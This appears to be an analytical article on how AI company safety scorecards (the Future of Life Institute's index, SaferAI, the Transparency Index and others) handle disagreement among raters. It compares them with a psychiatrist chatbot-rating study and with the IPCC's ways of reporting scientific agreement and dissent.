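Agreement also doesn't show that the scorers had all the evidence. For the six companies that did not submit their own reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves and ran an AI agent on the same task. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company but missed information the researchers had found on an average of eight. The team combined both sets of findings before scoring. Without the agent, two scorers could have wrongly agreed that a company disclosed nothing because they had read the same incomplete file.

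### What discussion removes

Discussion is a good way to deal with errors, such as one scorer overlooking a document. Readers would learn little about the company from seeing the mistaken score.

But many of the disagreements in the White House study were probably of another kind. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the initial disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which was often vague and hard to apply to particular companies. Another cause was that some companies document their practices in much more detail than others. If two careful readers often cannot agree on whether a company has kept a promise, the promise is probably too vague. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that governments ask for more precise commitments.

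One commitment was to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with two organizations that combat child exploitation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of exploitative material. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicts them. They apply this rule to all companies and explain it openly. Still, someone who thinks the encryption outweighs the partnerships would give Meta a zero without misreading the evidence. In the scores, Meta's point looks the same as the one all 16 companies earned for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the two scorers initially differed on Meta.

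The team also wrote some of the detailed criteria during scoring, in response to disagreements. This probably improved the final scores, but it makes the agreement rate harder to interpret because some initial scores may predate the rules the team eventually adopted.

Wang and colleagues publish all 480 final scores with a justification and references for each. A company gets a zero if its documents fall short or if the search found no documents, and the justifications and references let readers tell which reason applies.

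It also lets readers catch errors. The study's abstract puts the average score for protecting model weights at 17 percent, while the results section puts it at 22.9 percent. Of the 16 companies, 11 met none of the three indicators, three met two, and two met one. That makes 8 points out of 48, or 17 percent, so the abstract is right. Readers can't check the discussions this way, because they have only the final scores and can't tell which 117 of them began as disagreements.

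The Transparency Index gives more detail about how companies changed the scores than about how the scorers changed each other's minds. In 2023 the team sent each company its 100 scores with sources and justifications, and all ten companies responded during the two-week process. The 2024 process took longer and included emails and video meetings, and the companies approved the final reports before release.

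In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average final score was 9.71 points higher than the initial one, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of the increase presumably came from new disclosures, so it doesn't measure how often the scorers were wrong. The process is also better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high, because a company has no reason to point out that it received a point it didn't deserve.

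### One scorer, then reviewers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, uses a different process. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are the policies in which developers set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores, using a seven-step scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent.

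Each item had only one initial scorer. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". Some disagreements therefore probably remained, but Stelling and colleagues don't say how many, or how many of the initial scores changed. They describe no independent second scoring, so readers can't calculate an agreement rate like the Transparency Index's. A reviewer who knows that a colleague gave 25 percent may also be less likely to give 75 than one who scores independently.

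SaferAI's explanations of its scores are unusually thorough. For every score, it publishes the relevant quotations from the company's framework, its reasoning, and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. For instance, Anthropic scored 75 percent on having a dedicated executive risk officer because its framework documents a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning an adjacent role. Readers can look up the passages and decide whether they agree with these scores.

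Readers can also disagree with the scoring rules. Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary wording such as "may consider" because outsiders cannot hold a company to it. Google DeepMind's framework uses such wording more than Meta's does, which helps explain why it scored 20 percent overall and Meta's scored 21. A reader who thinks companies need flexibility at this stage could rank Google DeepMind above Meta, and the published reasoning shows which scores to change.

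Stelling and colleagues accept that the boundary between "partially addressed", worth 25 percent, and "moderately addressed", worth 50, is not always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators might choose either score for the same passage. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one score from 25 to 50 percent would change a company's overall result by about 0.4 percentage points. Three such changes would be enough to close a one-point gap, like the one between Meta and Google DeepMind or the one between Anthropic, at 34 percent, and OpenAI, at 33. The actual weights vary, so the number of changes needed could be higher or lower.

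None of this shows how the team arrived at its scores. Microsoft's 25 percent could be the first scorer's choice, which the reviewers accepted at once, or it could equally be a compromise between a zero and a 50. The published reasoning supports the final score and was presumably revised along with it, so it is a poor guide to the arguments the team rejected.

This matters most when readers have reason to want a second opinion. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third of the 12, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and sceptical readers can check the reasoning behind each of G42's scores, but they can't find out whether any reviewer thought a score was too high.

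Dividing the scoring between two researchers also makes the study's four dimensions hard to compare. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 percent on governance but only 39 to 54 percent on the other three dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still immature. That is plausible, but governance also had a different scorer, who may have been readier to give high marks. Leniency on every criterion would have raised typical scores too, and the median for governance, 20 percent, is close to the medians for the other dimensions. The governance scorer could still have used a wider range of marks. The two researchers could test this by each scoring a sample of the other's criteria.

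Rankings within a dimension don't have this problem, because the same person scored all 12 companies.

SaferAI has updated its ratings since the study. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest version to July 2026 and mentions no change in how SaferAI scores companies.

### A rating by one person

AI Lab Watch is a website that scores AI companies on what they do to avert extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a project of Zach Stein-Perlman and says it was last updated in September 2025. If the scores are Stein-Perlman's own judgments, as this description suggests, there is no disagreement among raters to report.

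That is a respectable way to produce a rating, and everyone knows whose judgment to dispute. But a percentage looks the same whether one person or a panel produced it. Stelling and colleagues, for example, compare their ranking with AI Lab Watch, which scored Google DeepMind at 20 percent and Meta at 5, and with the AI Safety Index, which also puts Google DeepMind ahead. Readers might take this as one panel confirming another, but one of the two ratings may be a single person's opinion.

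A lone rater could still score some companies twice and publish how many scores changed. That would show how stable the rater's judgments are, but not whether other raters would agree.

One person's choices can also influence a larger panel. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of technical safety research as evidence for its Existential Safety domain, and adds newer work and companies that the tracker doesn't cover. It bases its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but leaves the grades to its own reviewers. Sharing evidence is sensible because it saves seven experts from repeating the same search. But if the evidence omits an important document, all the reviewers may overlook it, and their grades could be close for that reason.

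### A proposal to report the variance

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contains the most explicit plan for reporting disagreement, though it grades no actual company. The paper proposes that experts grade each framework on a six-grade scale from A to F on seven criteria, such as credibility, robustness and transparency. It suggests three ways to organize the grading, which differ in how much disagreement they would reveal.

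The simplest method Alaga and colleagues propose is a survey in which independent experts grade each criterion and may add their reasons, their main uncertainties and suggestions for improvement. They would prefer more than 20 participants but doubt that enough qualified people would take part. The organizer then reports the average grade for each criterion and can also document the variance, the reasons and the main uncertainties in a written report. An organizer who published only the averages would still be following the proposal. The paper's sample results, for five imaginary frameworks, are a grid of single letters that doesn't show how far the graders differed.

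The second method is a Delphi study. Experts grade separately, see the group's results and an anonymous summary of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can then revise their grades. The organizers may repeat these steps until the experts agree, but Alaga and colleagues don't consider agreement necessary. The final report would cover areas of disagreement as well as consensus. In the Transparency Index and the White House study, by contrast, discussion continued until each item had one score.

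Experts in a Delphi study also give grades before and after the workshop discussion. If the organizer published the spread of both sets of grades, readers could see how much the discussion narrowed the range, but not whether the experts had found better arguments or simply deferred to someone. Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. The same could happen when two scorers settle a disagreement in private, particularly if one is senior to the other.

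The remaining option is an audit, which would give graders confidential documents and access to a company's staff. They could reach better-informed judgments, but they would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements. An auditor who disagreed with the others because of a confidential document might then be unable to explain why in public. The proposal includes no guidance on how graders should report their disagreements.

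Alaga and colleagues expect graders to differ because the paper's seven criteria are hard to measure objectively. They think the middle grades will be especially hard to tell apart. A spread between C and D might therefore mean only that the line between those grades is unclear, while a spread between A and E would be a serious disagreement about the framework. They also advise against a single overall grade, partly because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. If a framework failed on credibility and robustness but got an A for everything else, an average would make it look quite good even though it would not deserve praise.

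### The ratings compared

| Rating | Scorers per item | Independent at first? | How differences are settled | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, 2026, by the Future of Life Institute | Up to 7, with the number per domain unpublished | Apparently | Averaging | A letter per company and domain, and selected comments |
| SaferAI's framework ratings, by Stelling and colleagues | 1, then 2 reviewers | No second independent score described | Review and revision until disagreements are "minimal" | Final scores, with quotations and reasoning for all 780 |
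| Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025, latest edition by Wan and colleagues | 2 | Yes | Discussion until the scorers agree, then responses from companies | Final scores, company reports and the overall agreement rate |
| White House commitments, by Wang and colleagues | 2 | Yes | Discussion among all four authors | Final scores with justifications, the agreement rate and the main causes of disagreement |
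| AI Lab Watch | Apparently 1 | Does not apply | Does not apply | One person's scores |
| Survey proposed by Alaga and colleagues | Preferably more than 20 | Yes | Averaging | Average grades, with variance and reasons optional |
| Delphi study proposed by Alaga and colleagues | Not specified | Yes, in the first round | Discussion and revised grades, with agreement optional | A report on consensus and disagreement |

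## How far apart are expert judgments of AI safety likely to be?

Experts who grade the same company probably differ by well over half a letter grade on average. This is a rough estimate based on a study from another field, in which psychiatrists rated chatbot responses. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades for the AI Safety Index confidential, so outsiders can only calculate how large the disagreement could have been.

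### The limit that an average sets

A panel mean limits how much the reviewers can have disagreed:

variance ≤ (highest possible grade − mean) × (mean − lowest possible grade)

This limit holds because a grade's distance from the top of the scale multiplied by its distance from the bottom is never negative. The average of this product over all the reviewers equals the right-hand side of the formula minus the variance, so the variance can't exceed the right-hand side. The two are equal only if every reviewer gives either the highest or the lowest grade on the scale.

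The Future of Life Institute uses a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. With a mean of 2.0, the variance can be at most 2.3 × 2.0, or 4.6, which is a standard deviation of 2.14. With a mean of 0.2, the limit is 4.1 × 0.2, or 0.82, and the standard deviation is at most 0.91. (The variance here divides by the number of reviewers. Dividing by one less, as in the examples of Panels A to C, raises the limit on the standard deviation by 8 percent for seven reviewers and 22 percent for three.)

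The Summer 2026 index has 54 domain grades, six for each of nine companies. The institute appears to round each mean down to a letter grade, so each letter covers a range of means.

| Published domain grade | Number of grades | Possible mean | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 18 | 0 to 0.69 | 0 to 1.58, depending on the mean |
| D−, D or D+ | 18 | 0.70 to 1.69 | 1.59 to 2.10 |
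| C−, C or C+ | 12 | 1.70 to 2.69 | 2.08 to 2.15 |
| B−, B or B+ | 6 | 2.70 to 3.69 | 1.50 to 2.08 |

The limit on the standard deviation is nearly useless for middling grades, because an average of C could come from a panel split between A+ and F or from seven reviewers who all gave a C. The limit would be tighter if nobody used the top of the scale. For example, if no reviewer gave Google DeepMind more than a B for Current Harms and the mean was 2.0, the standard deviation could be at most 1.41.

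Failing grades imply more agreement, but they still leave room for wide disagreement. Six Fs and one A+ average 0.61, which is still an F. For some companies, the overall score limits the possible disagreement further. Mistral scored 0.33, so its six domain means add up to about 2. One of them is a D−, worth at least 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 for the other five, all Fs. Those five means therefore average at most 0.26, and the standard deviation among reviewers, averaged over the five domains, can be no more than about 1.0.

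Even that agreement is partly due to the scale, which has no grade below F. A reviewer who thinks a company is careless and one who thinks it is a danger to the world may both give it an F.

### Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud

Z.ai came fifth in the Summer 2026 index with 0.88, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud with 0.87, even though its letter grades are lower overall. The two companies have the same grade in five domains, but in Governance and Accountability Z.ai has an F and Alibaba Cloud has a D−. Averaging the grade-point values of their letters would give Z.ai 0.57 and Alibaba Cloud 0.68.

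The published order can still be right, because each letter grade covers a range of means. To produce Z.ai's score, its six domain means must add up to at least 5.25. Its C−, D and D− together contribute less than 4.3, so its three Fs must contribute more than 0.95. Each F is worth less than 0.7, so at least two of those three means are above zero. In each of those two domains, at least one reviewer gave Z.ai a passing grade and at least one failed it. The same calculation doesn't show disagreement among Alibaba Cloud's reviewers, who could all have given it an F in both of its failing domains.

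One changed grade could reverse the order. If a single reviewer had given Alibaba Cloud a D− instead of an F in a domain with seven graders, its overall score would have risen by 0.017. That might have been enough, because both scores are rounded and the real gap is between 0 and 0.02. In a domain with three graders, the same change would have raised the score by 0.039 and certainly put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

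The gap is also tiny compared with any plausible disagreement among reviewers. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain, giving 30 comparisons between the two companies, and the differences had a standard deviation of only 0.3, about one step on the scale. If the reviewers were a random sample, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.055, more than five times the published gap. They are not a random sample, but their individual grades would still show how many of them put Z.ai ahead. They had reasons to differ, since the Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with more transparency than its Chinese peers and Alibaba Cloud with better benchmark results than expected.

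When the gap between two companies' scores is larger, their ranking can hold even if reviewers disagree a lot. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32. If seven reviewers graded every domain, one of them could have given Google DeepMind straight A+s and Meta straight Fs, and the other six would still have put Google DeepMind ahead on average. But if three reviewers graded each domain, one such reviewer could have produced the whole gap.

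### Why other ratings rank the companies differently

SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. The index's Safety Frameworks domain, the part closest to what SaferAI measures, gives a more mixed picture:

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
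| AI Safety Index, Summer 2025, overall | 1.76 | 1.06 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2025, Safety Frameworks | D+ | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025, overall | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025, Safety Frameworks | C+ | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026, overall | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026, Safety Frameworks | C | C− |

Much of the conflict therefore comes from the ratings measuring different things. Google DeepMind and Meta tied on safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), so Google DeepMind's whole lead came from the other five domains. The biggest difference was in Information Sharing, where Google DeepMind got a B and Meta a D. Among the five companies in both ratings, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C for Safety Frameworks, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got a D+, which is consistent with SaferAI's order.

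SaferAI gives a similar explanation. It counts only what a framework commits the company to do, while other ratings count safety research and model cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and limits. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release.

The Winter 2025 grades are harder to explain this way. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a full letter more than Meta for safety frameworks, using the same four indicators as in 2026, which it took from SaferAI. Differences in weighting may account for some of that. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, and Meta leads on three of them:

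| SaferAI dimension | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 11% | 15% |

Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25 to 40 percent, and dividing the remaining 60 percent equally among the other criteria, would put Google DeepMind ahead without changing any scores. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index is free to weight the criteria this way. But the index's reviewers may also have judged the same passages differently, or read newer versions of the frameworks, and readers can't tell from the published grades which of these explanations apply.

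AI Lab Watch's 15-point gap deserves less weight than its size suggests. The site's author wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the current version, and described the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, the author replied that they were much better than nothing.

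The ratings also conflict, to a smaller degree, over which company ranks first. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI both put Anthropic first, while Wang and colleagues put OpenAI first, by one indicator out of 30. Wang and colleagues scored companies' promises to the White House on matters such as watermarking and bug bounties, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company could easily rank first on those promises and second on its plans for catastrophic risks.

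### Three psychiatrists and 8,640 ratings

Jafari and colleagues recorded every expert's ratings, so their study is a better guide to the spread within a panel. Their psychiatrists, who disagreed about how a chatbot should state its limits, also rated seven other factors. Four language models, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, each answered 90 invented prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. The three psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. They scored the severity and likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries, and whether the response suggested practical next steps.

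Single-rater reliability, the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist's ratings, was between 0.09 and 0.30 on every factor. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. For all the ratings together, reliability was 0.27, so only about 27 percent of the variance came from real differences between the responses.

Jafari and colleagues call the disagreement systematic. One psychiatrist rated responses higher than the strictest colleague did in 52 percent of comparisons and lower in only 15 percent. In interviews, the three reviewers described different priorities. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the user to seek help, and the third whether it suited the user's culture and circumstances.

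There is strong evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict about boundaries, where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20. Alpha was also negative for three other factors, but so close to zero that the psychiatrists may have agreed about as often as by chance. Differences in severity may also have lowered these values.

The two harm scales are also ambiguous. The paper defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but it interprets high harm scores as more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest about empathy and boundaries gave the highest harm scores, about 4.7 and 4.8. This could mean that the psychiatrist considered the responses more dangerous than the other reviewers did, or safer. The paper attributes this psychiatrist's scores to a single coherent outlook, in which the responses were both more harmful and less helpful, but that explanation works only if high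 scores mean more harm.

The psychiatrists' scores were not wildly different despite their poor reliability, deviating from one another by about 0.52 points on average. If that is the average distance from the three raters' mean, the typical standard deviation was between 0.68 and 0.78. Grades from F to A also span four points, so this is equivalent to about 0.7 of a letter grade. This is between Panel A's 0.17 and Panel B's 1.41, and fairly close to the 0.87 of Panel C, the panel with one outlier.

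Averaging helps more than the low single-rater figures suggest. Jafari and colleagues report a reliability of 0.525 for the mean of all three psychiatrists. The standard formula that links the two figures is:

reliability of the mean = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one rater. With r at 0.269, the combined reliability of seven raters would be 0.72, which counts as good under the same convention. A second panel of seven similar experts would then produce a fairly similar ranking, even if its members disagreed with each other as much as the first panel's did.

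### From chatbot responses to companies

Company grades may be more consistent. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index range from one with detailed published policies to several with no safety framework, and reviewers can more easily agree on how to rank companies that differ so much. The institute also chose its panel, whose members may share more assumptions than three psychiatrists picked for their different specialties and approaches.

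Other differences suggest that the index's reviewers would disagree more than the psychiatrists did. The psychiatrists trained together and judged single responses, while a reviewer for the index weighs up to ten indicators for each grade, and the Future of Life Institute describes no joint training. Psychiatry also has its own history of disagreement, so its figures may overstate or understate disagreement about AI safety.

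The stakes of a domain are a poor guide to how much its grades differ. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about those on attention-deficit disorder, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46. But in Existential Safety, the index's highest-stakes domain, the reviewers were unanimous about two companies in Winter 2025, and six of the nine companies got an F in 2026, which limits the possible spread.

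The psychiatrists' disagreement also varied by chatbot. They disagreed most about boundaries when rating GPT-5 and most about empathy when rating Grok-4. The spread of reviewers' scores for one company may likewise be a poor guide to the spread for another, and a single figure for the whole index could hide strong disagreement about one company's governance.

The psychiatrists' ratings for severity and likelihood of harm were very strongly correlated (0.91). Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk. If the index's reviewers do the same, a reviewer who dislikes a company may give it lower scores in every domain, and averaging the six domains will not remove this bias.

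The measurements that directly concern AI developers come from narrower questions. Even on Wan and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, the two scorers initially differed on about one item in ten. Grading a company's whole approach to governance leaves much more room for judgment.

Experts seem to agree more readily on what companies should do. A 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues found broad expert support for many safety practices, and SaferAI later built some of them into its criteria. But two people who want independent audits can grade the same company differently. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic's framework for its commitments to third-party audits, but under Risk Assessment it quotes the criticism that the company has "no independent audit". A reviewer who gives credit for the commitments may choose a B where one who waits for an audit would choose a D.

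## How do climate assessments report disagreement among scientists?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates how much scientists agree on its main findings and lets governments record objections. It does not publish how individual authors judged a finding. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, so climate science has had much longer than AI safety to work out such rules.

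*Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) defines the IPCC's job as assessing what is known about human-caused climate change, its impacts and the possible responses, while staying neutral on policy. The IPCC does no research of its own. Instead, teams of scientists assess published studies and write the chapters of a major assessment, generally in three volumes. The IPCC's member governments then negotiate a short summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the chapters as a whole, and the authors remain responsible for the content.

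### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to rate the evidence for a finding separately from the agreement about it. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement can be low, medium or high. The combination determines what the authors should report:

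| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit instruction | No explicit instruction | Confidence or probability if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No explicit instruction | Confidence or probability if possible |

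If authors can't assign a confidence level, they print the two ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It generally rises with evidence and agreement, but authors don't use a formula, and they may give different confidence levels to two findings with the same evidence and agreement ratings. A confidence level can therefore fail to show why authors are unsure. "Medium confidence" could describe a question on which many good studies conflict, or one on which the only three studies agree. To find out which, readers need the "traceable account", the explanation of evidence and agreement that authors are supposed to give in the chapter.

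The guidance also limits findings of low and very low confidence to areas of major concern, so the published findings are likely to look more settled than the research as a whole.

Separate ratings would suit AI safety scorecards. If a scorecard noted that an F rested on limited evidence, readers could tell companies that disclose very little, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, from any with well-documented bad practices.

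### How likelihood differs from confidence

Confidence concerns whether a finding is valid, while likelihood is the probability that something will happen or is true. For example, one can have very high confidence that a fair coin has only a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
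| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Authors should use these terms only when they have high or very high confidence in a finding, and they then don't have to state the confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

The categories are wide and overlap. Three authors who put the probability of an outcome at 70, 85 and 98 percent could all accept "likely", and readers would not see the 28-point spread. The guidance recommends a numerical range or a full probability distribution when the evidence allows one. Even these would normally describe uncertainty about the climate, not the differences between the authors' estimates.

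### Two findings worked through

*Aspiring to consensus*, by IPCC chair Skea (2025), gives an example of each scale. One is the finding that warming is "likely" to exceed 1.5°C this century if emissions in 2030 match the pledges countries had announced before the 2021 UN climate summit.

Under the guidance, authors reach such a statement in several steps:

1. They assess the studies that estimate future warming from those emissions, and how well the studies agree.
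2. They decide whether they have at least high confidence in the result. Otherwise they should not use the likelihood scale.
3. They judge the probability of exceeding 1.5°C to be at least about 66 percent, which makes it "likely". The chance of staying below 1.5°C is then at most about a third, or "unlikely".
4. They explain their reasoning in the chapter.

The probability depends on the emissions assumed for 2030 and does not include the chance that countries break their pledges. Under the guidance, authors should assess the certainty of a cause and of its effect separately.

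The other finding, rated "high confidence", is that progress in aligning finance with the Paris Agreement remains slow and that climate finance is unevenly distributed. This describes the present, so a probability would add little. But one rating covers both claims, so readers can't tell whether the authors were equally sure of each. They also can't tell from the rating alone whether the evidence was robust or the agreement was high.

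The IPCC does not have to attach a rating to very strong findings. In 1995 it wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. By 2007 it had very high confidence that human activity since 1750 had caused net warming, and its latest assessment calls human influence on warming "unequivocal".

### Agreement in the literature and among authors

"Agreement" can refer to the published studies or to the people assessing them. The IPCC (2013), in its procedures for preparing reports, refers to agreement in the scientific, technical and socio-economic literature. Mastrandrea and colleagues write only "degree of agreement", while *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, uses the term "expert agreement".

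Agreement among studies can differ from agreement among a chapter's authors. If half the studies on a question point one way and half the other, ten authors could unanimously rate agreement as low. If nearly all the studies agree but four of the ten authors distrust the method that the studies share, the chapter might still report high agreement. The IPCC's procedures don't require authors to vote on their findings or to publish how many supported each one, so readers would learn of the four authors' doubts only if the text described them.

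Reviewers on an AI safety panel judge companies themselves, with no large literature of company grades to assess. A publisher that printed "high agreement" on a scorecard would therefore need to explain that the term meant agreement among reviewers.

In the IPCC's guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a shared view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to those in earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the group talks. Authors who skip this step may overlook important views and publish ranges that are too narrow. A team that follows the advice has a record of how much its members' views differed at first, much like the first round of the Delphi study that Alaga and colleagues proposed for AI safety frameworks. Mastrandrea and colleagues do not ask the team to publish this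 record.

### When a differing view must appear

The IPCC has separate rules for scientists' views and governments' objections. Under its principles, differing views on scientific matters "shall, as appropriate in the context, be represented" in the report itself. Its procedures also require authors to identify competing views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them, and to record valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus.

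These rules protect minority opinions better than anything in the AI Safety Index, because authors have to include reasons as well as conclusions. But the authors who wrote the consensus view also decide whether a competing view is valid and well supported enough to include. To check them, the IPCC appoints two to four review editors for each chapter, who can't be among its authors and have to make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies. If significant scientific differences remain, an annex should describe them. The rules don't require the report to say who holds each view or how many people do.

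Governments that cannot reach consensus on approving or accepting an IPCC report can dissent by name, and their differing views must be "explained and, upon request, recorded". The IPCC records disagreements about policy or procedure in the report of the meeting rather than in the assessment.

Skea shows two footnotes from the 2007 volume on cutting emissions. Austria "could not agree" with a sentence on how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030. The note gives no reason. Tuvalu objected to the phrase "low costs" in a passage on forests and cited a page of the underlying report, which noted that costs rise significantly once the value of other land uses is included. Tuvalu's note is more useful because readers can check the argument. Both notes appear with the passages they dispute, so readers do not have to search for the objections.

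Other objections concern a report's scope or status. When governments accepted the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, Saudi Arabia complained that the report's references to national climate pledges went beyond the agreed mandate. The United States stated that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Readers can learn about the politics of a report from such statements, but little about how much climate scientists disagree.

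Negotiators can also settle a dispute over wording with an explanatory footnote. One in the latest assessment says that scientists do not universally use the term "nature-based solutions", partly because of concern that it suggests nature alone can solve climate change. The footnote does not identify who raised the objection.

### Publishing the reviewers' comments

Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments review the second. After governments accept the final version, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses on its website. Readers can find objections that don't appear in the final text and see why the authors rejected them.

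This shows disagreement between authors and outside reviewers but not the arguments among authors in their own meetings, although a response may hint at a compromise.

Readers also get this information late. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of its next volume on physical science between August 10 and October 2, 2026. Under IPCC procedures, the draft is confidential until governments accept the report. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that, as of December 4, governments had again put off deciding when to publish the next assessment, so nobody can yet say when the comments will become public.

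A scorecard could adapt the procedure on a much smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute already publishes the evidence its reviewers read. It could also publish the reviewers' written justifications and its own responses to requests for corrections, without revealing which reviewer gave which grade.

### Sea level and the missing extreme

The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave a range for future sea-level rise that left out ice loss from poorly understood processes, because models could not yet represent how fast the ice sheets might slide into the sea. The range was therefore narrower than the full uncertainty, and a reader could easily mistake its upper end for the worst case.

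Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the focus on consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that the published numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. Governments had needed a consensus while the basic science was in doubt. Once they accepted the science, it mattered more to describe the uncertainty in full, including extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out or play down. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, Oppenheimer had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports.

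*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply by scientists in the same journal, called several of the statements misleading and disputed that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk of a large rise. The two sides disagreed partly about the cause. Authors may omit a number because they can't agree on one, or because the published research doesn't support one. The second reason is legitimate, and only the first involves suppressing a disagreement. But either can leave readers with a range that is too narrow, and any caveat printed beside it is lost when people repeat only the range.

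IPCC authors also have an incentive to present a united front. *Scientific consensus-seeking* describes how the IPCC's supporters treat a stronger consensus as giving it more authority, while critics attack the consensus to weaken that authority. Authors might therefore worry that opponents will exploit any visible dissent. The evidence on whether public disagreement among experts reduces readers' trust is mixed enough to need separate discussion.

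In 2021 the IPCC instead gave a main range for sea-level rise and separately showed a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome in which poorly understood ice-sheet processes cause a much larger rise. Readers could see the extreme case without mistaking it for the expected one. This matches the 2010 guidance, in which Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the extremes of a distribution because an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if its consequences are large or irreversible.

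An extreme outcome differs from a minority opinion, since every author might agree that there is a small chance of a very large rise. In Panel C, where six reviewers gave a C+ and one gave an F, the seventh reviewer may think that F is the right grade, not just an unlikely possibility. The same presentation would still work, because the publisher could report C+ as the median and show the F separately with its reasons, instead of averaging the grades into a 1.97 that matches no reviewer's view.

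### How consistently authors use the language

A confidence level is useful for comparing findings only if different teams mean the same thing by it. In the early assessments, chapter teams described uncertainty in their own ways. For the 2007 assessment, the IPCC's three working groups could choose among several approaches. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) explains that the 2010 guidance was meant to distinguish the scales more clearly and make all three groups apply them consistently.

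The 2010 guidance did not fully succeed. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that critics found inconsistent use in the fifth assessment, the first to follow the guidance, and that the differences between the three scales remain unclear. The study examines how authors understood and applied the language in three later special reports, and points out that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010 despite the criticism. The problem resembles differences in severity between reviewers. If one chapter team says "high confidence" where another would say "medium", a reader may mistake a difference between teams for a difference in the science.

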